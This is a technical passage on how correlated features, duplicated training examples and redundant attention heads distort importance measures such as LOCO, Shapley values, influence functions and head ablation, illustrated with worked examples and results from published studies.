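Extrapolation can inflate the scores too. Liang and colleagues took their design from Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, who had studied how shuffling makes a model predict for combinations of values absent from its training data. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling one of them produces pairs of values, about a third of which are further apart than the two values in 99.7% of real pairs. A forest can predict badly for such pairs, and the error then counts towards the feature's importance. A linear model with the right coefficients avoids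 this problem because its predictions stay correct outside the range of the data. For that model, shuffling raises the squared error by $2\beta^2$ times the feature's variance, whatever the correlation.

### Replacements that preserve the correlation

An analyst can replace a feature's value with a random one that is plausible given the other features, instead of shuffling freely. Strobl and colleagues proposed this *conditional permutation* for random forests in 2008. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, with squared error and the best possible model, half the resulting rise in error equals the rise from deleting the feature and refitting (LOCO). Conditional permutation avoids impossible combinations but, like LOCO, gives correlated features low scores.

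Liang and colleagues tested a related method, *conditional predictive impact*, which replaces a feature with a *knockoff*. A knockoff is an artificial copy built so that swapping it with the original leaves the correlations among all the features unchanged. With a correctly specified linear model, features 1 and 2 ranked correctly while their correlation was below 0.5, but fell in rank once it reached 0.5. With a random forest, they ranked too high below 0.5 and also fell once the correlation reached that level.

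The change comes at 0.5 because of a constraint that Liang and colleagues prove for two features. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the features and $r$ the correlation between each feature and its own knockoff, which would ideally be 0. The swapping rule requires $X_1$ to have a correlation of $\rho$ with the knockoff of $X_2$. If every variable has variance 1, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[(X_1 - X_2) + (\tilde X_1 - \tilde X_2)\right] = 4(1 + r - 2\rho)$$

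A variance cannot be negative, so $r$ must be at least $2\rho - 1$. It can therefore be 0 when $\rho$ is 0.5 or less, but must be at least 0.8 when $\rho$ is 0.9. In a linear model, the replacement raises the squared error by $2\beta^2(1-r)$, which falls from $2\beta^2$ at $r = 0$ to $0.4\beta^2$ at $r = 0.8$.

Liang and colleagues call this a failure of the knockoff construction, but a perfect conditional replacement would do no better. A value drawn from the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$ has a correlation of $\rho^2$ with the original, or 0.81 when $\rho$ is 0.9. Any replacement that preserves a strong correlation between the features must resemble the value it replaces, so the error can't rise much.

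### Refitting without the feature

Unlike Liang and colleagues, Verdinelli and Wasserman tested LOCO, using four simulated models with 1,000 rows each. Du and colleagues reused essentially the same four models with 2,000 rows and averaged their results over 100 repetitions. The two studies share an author and a design, so they are not independent evidence.

In the simplest model, $Y = 5X_1 + \varepsilon$. A second feature, $X_2$, is correlated with $X_1$ but has no effect of its own, and eight more features are irrelevant to $Y$. The predictable part of $Y$ has variance 25. At a correlation of 0.2, every method Du and colleagues tried identified $X_1$ as the important feature. At 0.8, LOCO's score for $X_1$ shrank, consistent with its exact value of $25(1 - 0.8^2) = 9$.

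The score also shrank for *normalised LOCO*, the version divided by the feature's unpredictable variance. In this model its exact value is 25 at any correlation below 1, so redundancy alone can't explain the drop. The cause is probably that Du and colleagues estimated it with ordinary random forests. Verdinelli and Wasserman did the same in a simulation where the outcome depends on 21 correlated features. Their estimates fell further below the true value as the correlation rose, and the same thing happened with three software packages. In their other simulations they therefore fitted a linear regression first and used the forest only on its residuals.

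The second model, $Y = 5\cos X_1 + 5\cos X_2 + \varepsilon$, makes the two correlated features equally important. Raising their correlation from 0 to 0.8 increases the predictable variance from 10.0 to 16.2 but lowers the exact LOCO value of each feature from 5.0 to 3.0. Du and colleagues report that the LOCO variants and the Shapley value all substantially underestimate the importance of both features. Exact Shapley values add up to the predictable variance, so each feature should get 8.1 at a correlation of 0.8. The Shapley shortfall must therefore come from estimating the values with forests and a limited sample of submodels, not from the definition.

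In the third model, the product $X_1X_2$ affects the outcome only when $X_3$ is positive, and $X_4X_5$ only when $X_3$ is negative. Most LOCO variants again underestimated the importance of the correlated pair $X_1$ and $X_2$. The exception was decorrelated LOCO, which Verdinelli and Wasserman designed to remove the effect of correlation.

### Removing correlated features as a group

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlated features together. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of any set of features as the drop in accuracy of the best possible prediction when the set is left out. Accuracy can mean the variance explained, the share of correct classifications or another measure. In the simplest model above, removing $X_1$ and $X_2$ together lowers accuracy by 25, whatever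 their correlation.

This approach requires the analyst to train good models with and without the group, and to choose the right group. At a correlation of 0.8, removing $X_1$ together with an unrelated feature still gives a score of only 9. Even with the right group, the score of 25 doesn't show that $X_1$ alone produces the outcome.

Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest growing the group one feature at a time. The analyst starts with the feature of interest, adds the feature most strongly correlated with it, measures LOCO for the group, and repeats. They tried this on an outcome that depends on the product of two squared features, with a third feature correlated at 0.95 with both. LOCO understated the importance less as the group grew. However, the score may rise either because the added feature had been compensating for the first one or because the added feature is important itself.

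Averaging correlated features into one also removes the redundancy. Liang and colleagues tested this in their last two scenarios, where the models receive only the average of features 1 and 2. Both features affect the outcome in the third scenario, and only feature 2 does in the fourth. When the correlation was weak, the permutation and knockoff methods ranked the average too low relative to the linear model's coefficients, most noticeably in the fourth scenario. This may be because averaging two uncorrelated features halves the variance, so replacing the average changes the predictions less.

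### Calculating as if the features were independent

Decorrelated LOCO keeps the relationship between the features and the outcome but changes the distribution of the features. Let $x$ be the feature of interest and $z$ all the others. The calculation pairs every value of $x$ with every value of $z$, as if they were independent, and measures how much the expected outcome varies with $x$:

$$\psi_0 = \iint \left(\mu(x,z) - \mu_0(z)\right)^2 p(x)\,p(z)\,dx\,dz$$

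Here $\mu(x,z)$ is the expected outcome, $\mu_0(z)$ is its average over all values of $x$, and $p(x)$ and $p(z)$ are the separate distributions of $x$ and $z$. In a linear model the result is $\beta^2$ times the feature's variance, so it doesn't depend on the correlation.

But many of these pairs never occur in the data, so the model has to extrapolate, as it does after shuffling. Verdinelli and Wasserman designed their fourth model to expose this problem. The outcome is again $5X_1$ plus noise, but $X_2$ is now $3X_1^2$ plus noise, so a value of $X_1$ near 0 never occurs with a large $X_2$. Decorrelated LOCO was the measure least affected by correlation in their other simulations, but here its estimate was far too small. They call the correction "a Faustian bargain" because it trades one bias for another, and they recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice.

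Extra assumptions can reduce the need to extrapolate. In their 2021 paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman compared several versions of the measure on four test cases with 10,000 rows. They estimated each version with linear models, additive models and forests, giving twelve combinations of test case and method, and counted how often the confidence interval contained the true value in 100 runs. For the unrestricted version, this share ranged from 0% to 88%. A simpler version first discards every feature whose correlation with the feature of interest exceeds 0.5. Its intervals contained the true value in at least 98% of runs for five combinations and in no runs for the other seven.

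The best version assumes that the feature, or a few powers of it, affects the outcome through a weighted sum and through products with the other features. In ten combinations, its intervals contained the true value in at least 85% of runs, but in the remaining two they did so in only 30% and 0%. An analyst with real data would not know which case applied.

### Transforming the features and sharing out the credit

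Disentangled importance, the method Du and colleagues propose, also removes the correlation, but then assigns the importance back to the original features. It first transforms the features into new ones that are independent of each other, then measures how much each new feature matters, and finally divides that amount among the original features according to how strongly each varies with the new one.

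The simplest model shows the arithmetic. At a correlation of 0.8, two independent features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ reproduce the original pair:

$$X_1 = 0.894Z_1 + 0.447Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.447Z_1 + 0.894Z_2$$

Since $Y$ is $5X_1$ plus noise, it equals $4.47Z_1 + 2.24Z_2$ plus noise. Squaring these coefficients gives $Z_1$ an importance of 20 and $Z_2$ an importance of 5. The squared weights for $X_1$ are 0.8 and 0.2, so its score is $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 5 = 17$. The weights are swapped for $X_2$, so its score is 8. The scores add up to 25, and computing them doesn't require refitting any model.

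But $X_2$ gets 8 without affecting the outcome. Du and colleagues intend this because $X_2$ carries information about $Y$. They warn against using the scores to decide which features to keep. The scores also depend on the choice of independent features. In one example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies, and Du and colleagues use the shared value as one independent feature and unrelated noise as the other. If $Y$ is $5X_1$ plus noise, each copy scores 25. With the symmetric transformation used above, both scores instead approach 12.5 as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues accept that a different transformation defines a different measure, and ask analysts to report the one they used.

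In the fourth model, $X_2 = 3X_1^2$ plus noise, and the exact Shapley value of $X_2$ is 0. Knowing $X_2$ reduces uncertainty about the size of $X_1$ but not about its sign, so $X_2$ can't reduce the squared error of predicting $Y$, with or without $X_1$. Du and colleagues found that both their method and the Shapley value gave $X_2$ some importance, which they attributed to the information about size, but the positive Shapley estimate must be an error. They describe this model as a misspecified setting for their own method, since a linear transformation cannot make the two features independent.

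They also applied the method to HIV data with 832 features in 14 groups. They found that resistance to the antibody VRC01 depends mainly on features of its binding site and of the sugars attached to the virus, as Williamson and colleagues had found by applying a different method to the same data. The agreement is encouraging, but real data provide no true scores to check either method against.

### Using the joint effect to find redundant pairs

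Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, keep LOCO but remove features both singly and in pairs. If $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ are the losses from removing two features separately and $\Delta_{jk}$ is the loss from removing both, their score is

$$\mathrm{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}$$

This is the interaction $I$ from the previous section with its sign reversed. For that section's two refitted features, which have a correlation of 0.9, the score is $0.19 + 0.19 - 3.8 = -3.42$. A strongly negative score marks a pair whose members look unimportant separately but matter a great deal together. A strongly positive score is meant to mark features that work in combination, such as two independent features whose product determines the outcome.

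Little and colleagues tested the negative scores on a linear model in which one important pair of features had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9. They counted iLOCO as successful when that pair had the most negative score of any pair, and LOCO as successful when the two features had the two highest scores. As the pair's coefficients grew, iLOCO consistently found the pair, while LOCO often failed, especially at the higher correlation. The test was fairly easy, since no other features were correlated. Little and colleagues say they introduce this use of the score only briefly.

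The sign of iLOCO can also mislead. When the same two features have a correlation of $-0.9$, iLOCO is 0.18, which an analyst might mistake for a combined effect even though the outcome is a plain sum. If two features overlap and also have a combined effect, the two effects can cancel and leave a score near zero. Three exact copies of a feature act like the three-input OR gate, so every pair among them scores 0. Little and colleagues extend the formula to larger sets, which would detect the copies but would take much more computation.

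Removing even two features at a time takes a lot of computation, since 500 features form 124,750 pairs. To avoid refitting a model for each pair, Little and colleagues train thousands of small models on random subsets of the rows and features, then average the predictions of those that excluded the pair. For 10,000 rows and 500 features, this took about three minutes, compared with an hour and a half for the version that refits. The fast version works only if the model under study is itself such an ensemble.

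### Unique and shared contributions

LOCO measures how much accuracy is lost when a feature is removed, so it "underestimates" correlated features only if importance means something else. Verdinelli and Wasserman call LOCO's dependence on correlation "technically correct". A hospital deciding whether to stop ordering one of two overlapping blood tests needs to know how much accuracy it would lose. Du and colleagues agree that LOCO suits such decisions, and offer their own score for describing which features carry the predictive information.

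For $Y = 5X_1 + \varepsilon$ and a correlation of 0.8, the exact scores are:

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 9 | 0 | Accuracy lost by dropping the feature |
| Normalised or decorrelated LOCO | 25 | 0 | The squared coefficient |
| Shapley value | 17 | 8 | Average gain over all orders of adding features |
| Disentangled importance | 17 | 8 | Share of the information the features carry |

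All of these are correct, and a simulation can't show which one to use. The experimenter sets the coefficients and the correlation, but still has to decide which quantity to call importance. Liang and colleagues judge ranks by the coefficients, so they count it as an error when a forest gives a high rank to a feature with a coefficient of 0. Under Du and colleagues' definition, such a feature deserves some credit. They report that their method recovers the correct ranking in the third model, but they derived that ranking from their own definition. The result is evidence that their estimates work, but it doesn't show whether the definition is the right one.

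Simulations are more decisive when they show that an estimate differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Normalised LOCO falls below 25 in a forest, decorrelated LOCO is too small where data are missing, and a feature whose exact Shapley value is 0 gets a positive estimate. These are errors whichever definition of importance one prefers.

Verdinelli and Wasserman take a stronger position on features that are perfectly correlated. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical, then $5X_1$, $5X_2$ and $2X_1 + 3X_2$ all produce the same data. LOCO and the Shapley value still give each feature a definite score, as the previous section showed. The correlation doesn't change the true value of decorrelated LOCO, but it makes the confidence interval infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer this last result, though they acknowledge that this is a matter of opinion. They think the importance of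 a single feature can't be estimated in this case, and in their 2021 paper they call it "an impossible inferential task". The importance of the pair can still be estimated, since removing both features raises the prediction error by 25 under all three equations.

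## Retraining without duplicated or near-duplicate examples

Leave-one-out retraining can show little effect from deleting an example for two reasons. A copy of the example may remain in the training set, just as a correlated feature may remain in a table after another is removed. Even without a copy, randomness in training, such as in the initial weights and the order of the examples, can hide a small effect.

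Averaging over more retraining runs only reduces noise. If a copy of the removed example remains in the training set, the effect of removing that example really is small, and averaging only measures it more precisely.

### Random variation between training runs

Suppose a model's output on some test case varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example shifts the average output by 0.01. With independent runs, the experimenter needs about 800 trainings with the example and 800 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. If the experimenter pairs the runs so that their outputs have a correlation of 0.9, 80 pairs are enough.

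Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, used independent runs. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, retrained it with single examples left out, and recorded the retrained networks' outputs on one test case. They compared these outputs with predictions from *unrolled differentiation*, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how the final weights would shift if one example counted for slightly less. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to 0 in single runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds. The removals therefore had real but tiny effects. If they had had no effect, the averages would have differed only by chance, and no method could have predicted the differences.

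Measuring only the average prediction can also miss an example's effect. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also ranked random subsets of the training data by how much removing them changed the mean output, and again by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%.

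Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained GPT-2 small once on 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text and then 50 more times, each time leaving out a different one of 50 randomly chosen passages. They repeated this with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, every run started from the same weights and saw the passages in the same order. The batch that would have contained the missing passage had seven passages instead of eight, so the later batches didn't change.

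For each of 487 test passages, they then ranked the 50 removals by average effect and compared this ranking with one based on influence scores calculated from the full models alone. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for their own method and 0.365 for an older one, LoGRA. The scores didn't use the retrained models, so correlations of this size indicate that the retraining results contain a real signal. The 95% interval for their own method runs from 0.385 to 0.408, but it accounts only for the choice of test passages, and a different 50 removals might give a noticeably different figure.

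Neither experiment deliberately added copies, so neither shows how much redundancy reduced the effects. To separate redundancy from noise, an experimenter could train on four versions of the data: with both copies, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Averaging over enough random seeds would bring each measured effect close to its true value. If removing both copies then had a much larger effect than the two single removals combined, noise could not explain the difference.

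This kind of test requires a great deal of computation on large datasets. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing one example from billions is unlikely to cause a statistically significant change, so the importance of a single example may be "ill-defined". It adds that some training algorithms limit the effect of any one example by design, for instance to protect privacy. But a very small effect can still be well defined, even if measuring it takes an enormous number of training runs.

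### Adding up influence scores

The first-order influence estimate from the ridge regression example extends to models with many parameters, where researchers call it an *influence function*. It starts from the gradient $g_i$, which describes how the example's loss changes as each parameter of the trained model changes. It multiplies this by the inverse of the Hessian $H$, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves, because removing an example moves the parameters furthest where the loss is flattest. Dividing by the number of examples $N$ gives the predicted shift in the parameters, and multiplying by the gradient of the test loss $f$ gives the predicted change in that loss:

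$$\hat I(i) = \frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_i, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}g_i$$

The standard score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Each score assumes that the rest of the group is still in the training set.

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested such sums in 2019, mainly on linear classifiers. Ley and colleagues describe the study's correlation between predicted and actual group effects as surprisingly strong. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for the point that predictions can rank groups well even with large errors in the size of the effects. These descriptions are compatible, because predictions that were all a third of the actual effect would still rank the groups perfectly.

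Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in the group. They keep the predicted parameter shift but allow for the curvature of the test loss:

$$\hat I(S) = \frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j \in S}\kappa(i,j), \qquad \kappa(i,j) = u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

Here $u_S$ is the sum of the members' $u_i$, and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the test loss. If the test loss curves upwards in every direction, $\kappa$ is positive for two examples that shift the parameters in similar directions. For two-class logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is positive for two similar inputs if their labels agree and negative if their labels differ.

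They write in their introduction that summed scores overestimate the effect of near-duplicates, but in their derivation that the sum underestimates the effect of removing similar examples. Both statements are right because the introduction is about adding near-duplicates, and the error reverses for removal, as it did for the two training copies in the ridge regression.

The formula produces both errors because switching from removal to addition reverses the sign of the first term but not of the pairwise term. Suppose two near-duplicates have first-order scores of 1 each if they are helpful, or −1 each if they are harmful, and that the pairwise term comes to 0.8. The table shows the predicted change in test loss:

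| Change to the dataset | Sum of scores | With pairwise term | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove two helpful examples | +2.0 | +2.8 | Understates the harm |
| Add two helpful examples | −2.0 | −1.2 | Overstates the benefit |
| Remove two harmful examples | −2.0 | −1.2 | Overstates the benefit |
| Add two harmful examples | +2.0 | +2.8 | Understates the harm |

So summing individual scores can also overestimate the effect of removing a group of examples. Deleting several copies of a mislabelled image should improve the model less than the summed scores predict.

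Heo and colleagues tested removal on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, the same kind of network on images of clothing and on two regression datasets, and a larger network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each combination, they formed 50 groups, each containing a random training example and the examples for which the model's outputs were most similar. Most groups had 400 members. They then retrained without each group and compared the actual changes in test loss with the predictions.

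The rank correlation for simple sums ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero on the harder combinations. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, improving it by up to 0.67. But these groups are not near-duplicates in the ordinary sense, because a model that recognises two handwritten sevens with near certainty gives almost the same output for both, even if they look quite different. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the corrected predictions are the right size.

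For a more practical test of addition, they selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction-following examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and repeated this for seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Including the pairwise term, which penalises candidates that resemble those already selected, raised the average to 66.9. On a set of school mathematics problems, the three methods scored 19.4, 46.8 and 52.7, in that order. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, small selections of the highest-scoring examples covered only a few of the ten digits, which suggests that redundancy caused the poor results from individual scores.

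### What the sum leaves out

Choi and colleagues study differences within a group. A total score near zero can mean that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. They prove that the standard estimate is the centre of a set of points, one for each member, and measure the spread of those points with *Bregman information*. For a single test case, this is half the variance of the members' scores. In all three models they tested, random groups with a larger spread tended to have larger errors.

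Their correction splits a group into two clusters and weights each cluster's predicted parameter shift separately. It chooses the weights after subtracting the group's contribution to the curvature of the training loss, because removing the examples also removes that contribution. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 when every prediction is exact. Using two weights instead of one for the whole group raised the median $R^2$ from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30% of its data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

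These figures measure how closely Choi and colleagues' predictions agree with another calculation, not with retraining. That calculation starts from the trained model and penalises changes to its parameters and outputs. The groups were also random, so the results are weak evidence about near-duplicates. Bregman information couldn't detect exact copies, because their scores are identical and so have no spread, no matter how wrong the sum of those scores is.

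The two corrections address different errors, and the earlier ridge regression with two copies of one point shows how they fit together. Removing both copies raises the squared error at that point by 0.998. The estimates are:

| Method | Estimated rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.004 |
| With the pairwise term | 0.006 |
| With the group's curvature subtracted | 0.091 |
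| With both corrections | 0.998 |

The pairwise term alone hardly helps, because it relies on a predicted shift of 0.045 in the coefficient when the true shift is 0.952. Subtracting the group's curvature gives the correct shift if the method's damping constant equals the ridge penalty, but a straight-line estimate of the loss is still far too low. Using both corrections gives the exact answer here only because the losses are quadratic, which is not generally true of neural networks. Heo and colleagues combined their term with a different correction for the parameter shift, proposed by Basu and colleagues in 2020. The combination made little difference in some of their tests and substantially reduced the correlation in others.

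### Experiments on repeated data

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures how far image classifiers memorize individual training examples. It defines memorization as the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller datasets, giving each model a random 70% of the data. They didn't need to retrain once per example, because each model provides evidence about every example, whether or not it was in that model's subset.

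This design sometimes removes an example's copy as well. For example, models might label an unusual photograph correctly every time if they have trained on it or an exact copy, and 20% of the time otherwise. The photograph's memorization score would be 0.8 if the dataset had no copy of it, but leave-one-out retraining gives 0 when there is one. Of the random subsets that lack the photograph, 30% also lack the copy, so the estimate is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. With two extra copies, it drops to 0.07.

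Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, training 400 models on random subsets, each containing 25% of the documents. The photograph would score 0.6 in subsets of that size. Low scores for repeated text were useful to the researchers because they wanted to find documents that a model had memorized individually and filter out familiar phrases and templates.

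Repetition in the training data greatly increases memorization. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the share of sequences a model can complete word for word rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies. On a logarithmic scale, going from ten copies to nine is less than a twentieth of the way from ten to one, so removing a single copy of a thoroughly memorized text can have almost no effect on whether the model reproduces it.

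Text that occurs many times, such as licences and legal notices, also tends to be formulaic, so part of this pattern could come from the kind of text rather than the repetition. Inserting copies of artificial sequences into the training data avoids this problem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) did this in *Mosaic Memory* with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, then measured how well an attacker could distinguish the inserted sequences from ones the model had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 when the copies were exact and 0.87 when they differed in four tokens. In later experiments, they estimated that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

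### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the remedies for the photograph with one exact copy. Its last column gives the number of training runs needed for a dataset of 50,000 examples, not counting repeats to reduce noise.

| Method | Score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | 0 | 50,001 |
| Random subsets, 70% of the data | 0.24 | Thousands |
| Random subsets, 25% of the data | 0.60 | Hundreds or thousands |
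| Data Shapley | 0.40 | Up to 50,000 per random order |
| Remove both copies together | 0.80 for the pair | One per group, plus one |
| Delete one copy, then leave one out | 0.80 | One per remaining example, plus one |

Deleting duplicates before training is the simplest remedy, and it can improve the model too. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often. But the importance scores then describe a model trained on different data, so they don't show what the repetition contributed, and an auditor can't use them to explain an existing model.

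Removing whole clusters keeps the original model as the baseline. Ley and colleagues point out that leaving out each of $k$ groups takes $k+1$ training runs, instead of $n+1$ for $n$ individual examples, so 1,000 groups would need 1,001 runs. They also adapt influence functions to groups and report that this and similar adaptations run up to 10 to 50 times faster than scoring examples one by one. However, an influence function's group score is still the sum of its members' scores, so it has the same error for near-duplicates as the individual scores do. Retraining without the group accounts for all the redundancy inside it.

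The effect of removing a large group is also easier to distinguish from noise. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 232,585 blocks of text and removed the blocks with the highest influence scores for each of ten test passages. With only three seeds, removing 128 blocks, about 0.06% of the data, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) on those passages by 0.87 on average. Removing 10% of the blocks raised it by 7.9, though part of that increase may have come from training for fewer steps on the smaller dataset.

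With random subsets, the experimenter doesn't have to identify the copies. Smaller subsets are more likely to leave out all the copies of an example, so the photograph scores higher at 25% than at 70%. But a model trained on a quarter of the data is usually less accurate, and an example may matter more to it than to the full model. The estimates are also still too low for examples with many copies. With nine extra copies, the photograph would score only 0.06 even in the 25% subsets.

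Data Shapley divides the credit equally among copies, so each of two copies gets half of the 0.8. Calculating the values exactly would mean training on every possible subset. Researchers instead sample random orders and add the examples one at a time, which can still take one training run per example for each order. Ley and colleagues note that Ghorbani and Zou, who proposed the method, suggested grouping examples to make it manageable for large datasets. Copies in the same group no longer split the credit.

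### Deciding what counts as a near-duplicate

Except for random subsets and Data Shapley on single examples, these remedies depend on finding the copies first. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-duplicates need a threshold, and reasonable definitions give different answers. Lee and colleagues counted whole documents as near-duplicates if they differed by only a small proportion of edits, and separately searched for any run of 50 tokens that occurred more than once. In C4, about 3% of the documents were near-duplicates under the first definition, while the repeated runs made up about 7% of the tokens. A document can share a long passage with another and otherwise be new, so deleting the whole document would also remove unique information.

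Both methods can miss copies that still affect training. Shilov and colleagues spread the changed tokens through a sequence so that few long runs matched, with little loss of memorization. A search for repeated runs would leave all these near-copies in the training data, where the others would still mask the effect of removing any one of them. Paraphrases and translations are even harder to detect from their wording.

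Similar examples also can't always replace each other. Under a result that Heo and colleagues prove for logistic regression, two similar images with the same label are redundant, but two with different labels help the model place the boundary between the classes. A search that compares only the images would group each pair together.

Thresholds are also a problem because similarity can form chains. One version of a news story may closely match a second, and the second a third, although the first and third have little in common. Removing all three as a group may take out unrelated information along with the redundant text, but separating them may leave a substitute in the training set. If the groups are enlarged until nothing similar remains, the damage from removing one may not be due to redundancy. Removing every handwritten seven from MNIST, for example, would do great damage even if no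 two of them were interchangeable.

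## Ablating single heads and layers in trained language models

Testing an attention head takes far less computation than testing a training example, because researchers can ablate the head in the finished model instead of training a new one. They can therefore test every head in a model. Two 2019 studies of this kind on translation models both found that the models could do without a large share of their heads.

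### Pruning heads in 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested two transformers. One translates English into French, using an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. The other is BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set the output of one head at a time to zero without changing any weights.

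BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how closely a translation matches one written by a person. The intact model scored 36.05. The encoder has 96 attention heads, and only 8 changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed one at a time. For 4 of those 8, removal raised the score. In most layers of either model, a single head was enough. The main exception was the last layer through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

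Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model", then tested removing many heads together. They removed heads from across the whole network, 10% at a time, starting with those whose output had the least influence on the loss. Removing up to 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT caused no noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

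A sharp drop doesn't by itself prove redundancy. Michel and colleagues removed the least important heads first, so each step would have done more damage than the last even if the effects simply added up. A better test is to compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects, which they list for all 96 encoder heads. That sum is a gain of about 2.6 BLEU points, so if the effects added up, the model would translate better with no encoder attention at all. Even the 77 heads whose individual removal does the most damage add up to a loss of only 0.1 points. But when they removed about 77 heads, leaving a fifth of the encoder's heads, BLEU fell by about 6 points, to around 30.

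The spare heads seem to develop during training. In a smaller German–English model, the researchers repeated the pruning after each pass through the training data. After the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and still keep 85–90% of the original score.

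Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads with a much smaller drop in performance, but they let the model adapt. They gave each encoder head a gate that could switch it off, then continued training the encoder with a penalty for every open gate. An English–Russian model lost 0.15 BLEU with 10 of its 48 encoder heads left, and a version trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 with 4 left. The heads that lasted longest mostly had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

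Both experiments cut an encoder to about a fifth of its heads. The frozen model lost about 6 points, and the one that kept training lost 0.15. Further training probably explains part of this gap, because the remaining heads could learn to do the work of the missing ones, just as a refitted regression puts more weight on a correlated feature. It may not explain the whole gap, because the models, languages and pruning methods also differed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to stop it from taking over the encoder's work, but the encoder's remaining heads could still change. Their result shows that a much smaller encoder is enough for translation, but not that the 38 missing heads did nothing in the original model.

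### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after they ablated any one MLP except the first, but it failed when they ablated all the MLPs after the first. Eleven small effects can add up to a large one, so this alone is weak evidence that the MLPs compensate for one another. Their work on attention heads is stronger evidence of compensation because they also measured how the other heads changed.

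The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the final score, using a method they call *path patching*. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along routes to the final score that pass through no other head. All the other heads kept their original outputs. Replacing L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 this way lowered the logit difference most. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to the right name. The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called the three heads *name movers*.

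Every type of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56.

They then repeated the path patching with the three heads still ablated. Several heads that had contributed little in the intact model now supported the right name most. The two negative name movers also pushed less strongly against it, and one of them, L10H7, now supported it. The researchers defined the backup heads as the eight heads not already in the circuit that supported the right name with an effect above 2%.

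They acknowledge that this cutoff was arbitrary. The eight heads also behave differently from one another. Four attend to the right name and copy it, much like the name movers, two attend to both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John", the wrong answer. It is therefore safer to use "backup" to describe what a head contributed after the ablation than to treat it as a single function that all eight share.

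### Testing a circuit by removing parts of it

People sometimes judge a proposed circuit by running it alone, with the output of every head outside it replaced by that head's average output. Wang and colleagues call a circuit *faithful* if it then performs about as well as the full model. Their 26-head circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a faithful circuit can still leave out a substitute. If a model contains two identical circuits joined by an OR gate, either one alone reproduces the model's output, and a researcher who found only one would have no reason to look for the other.

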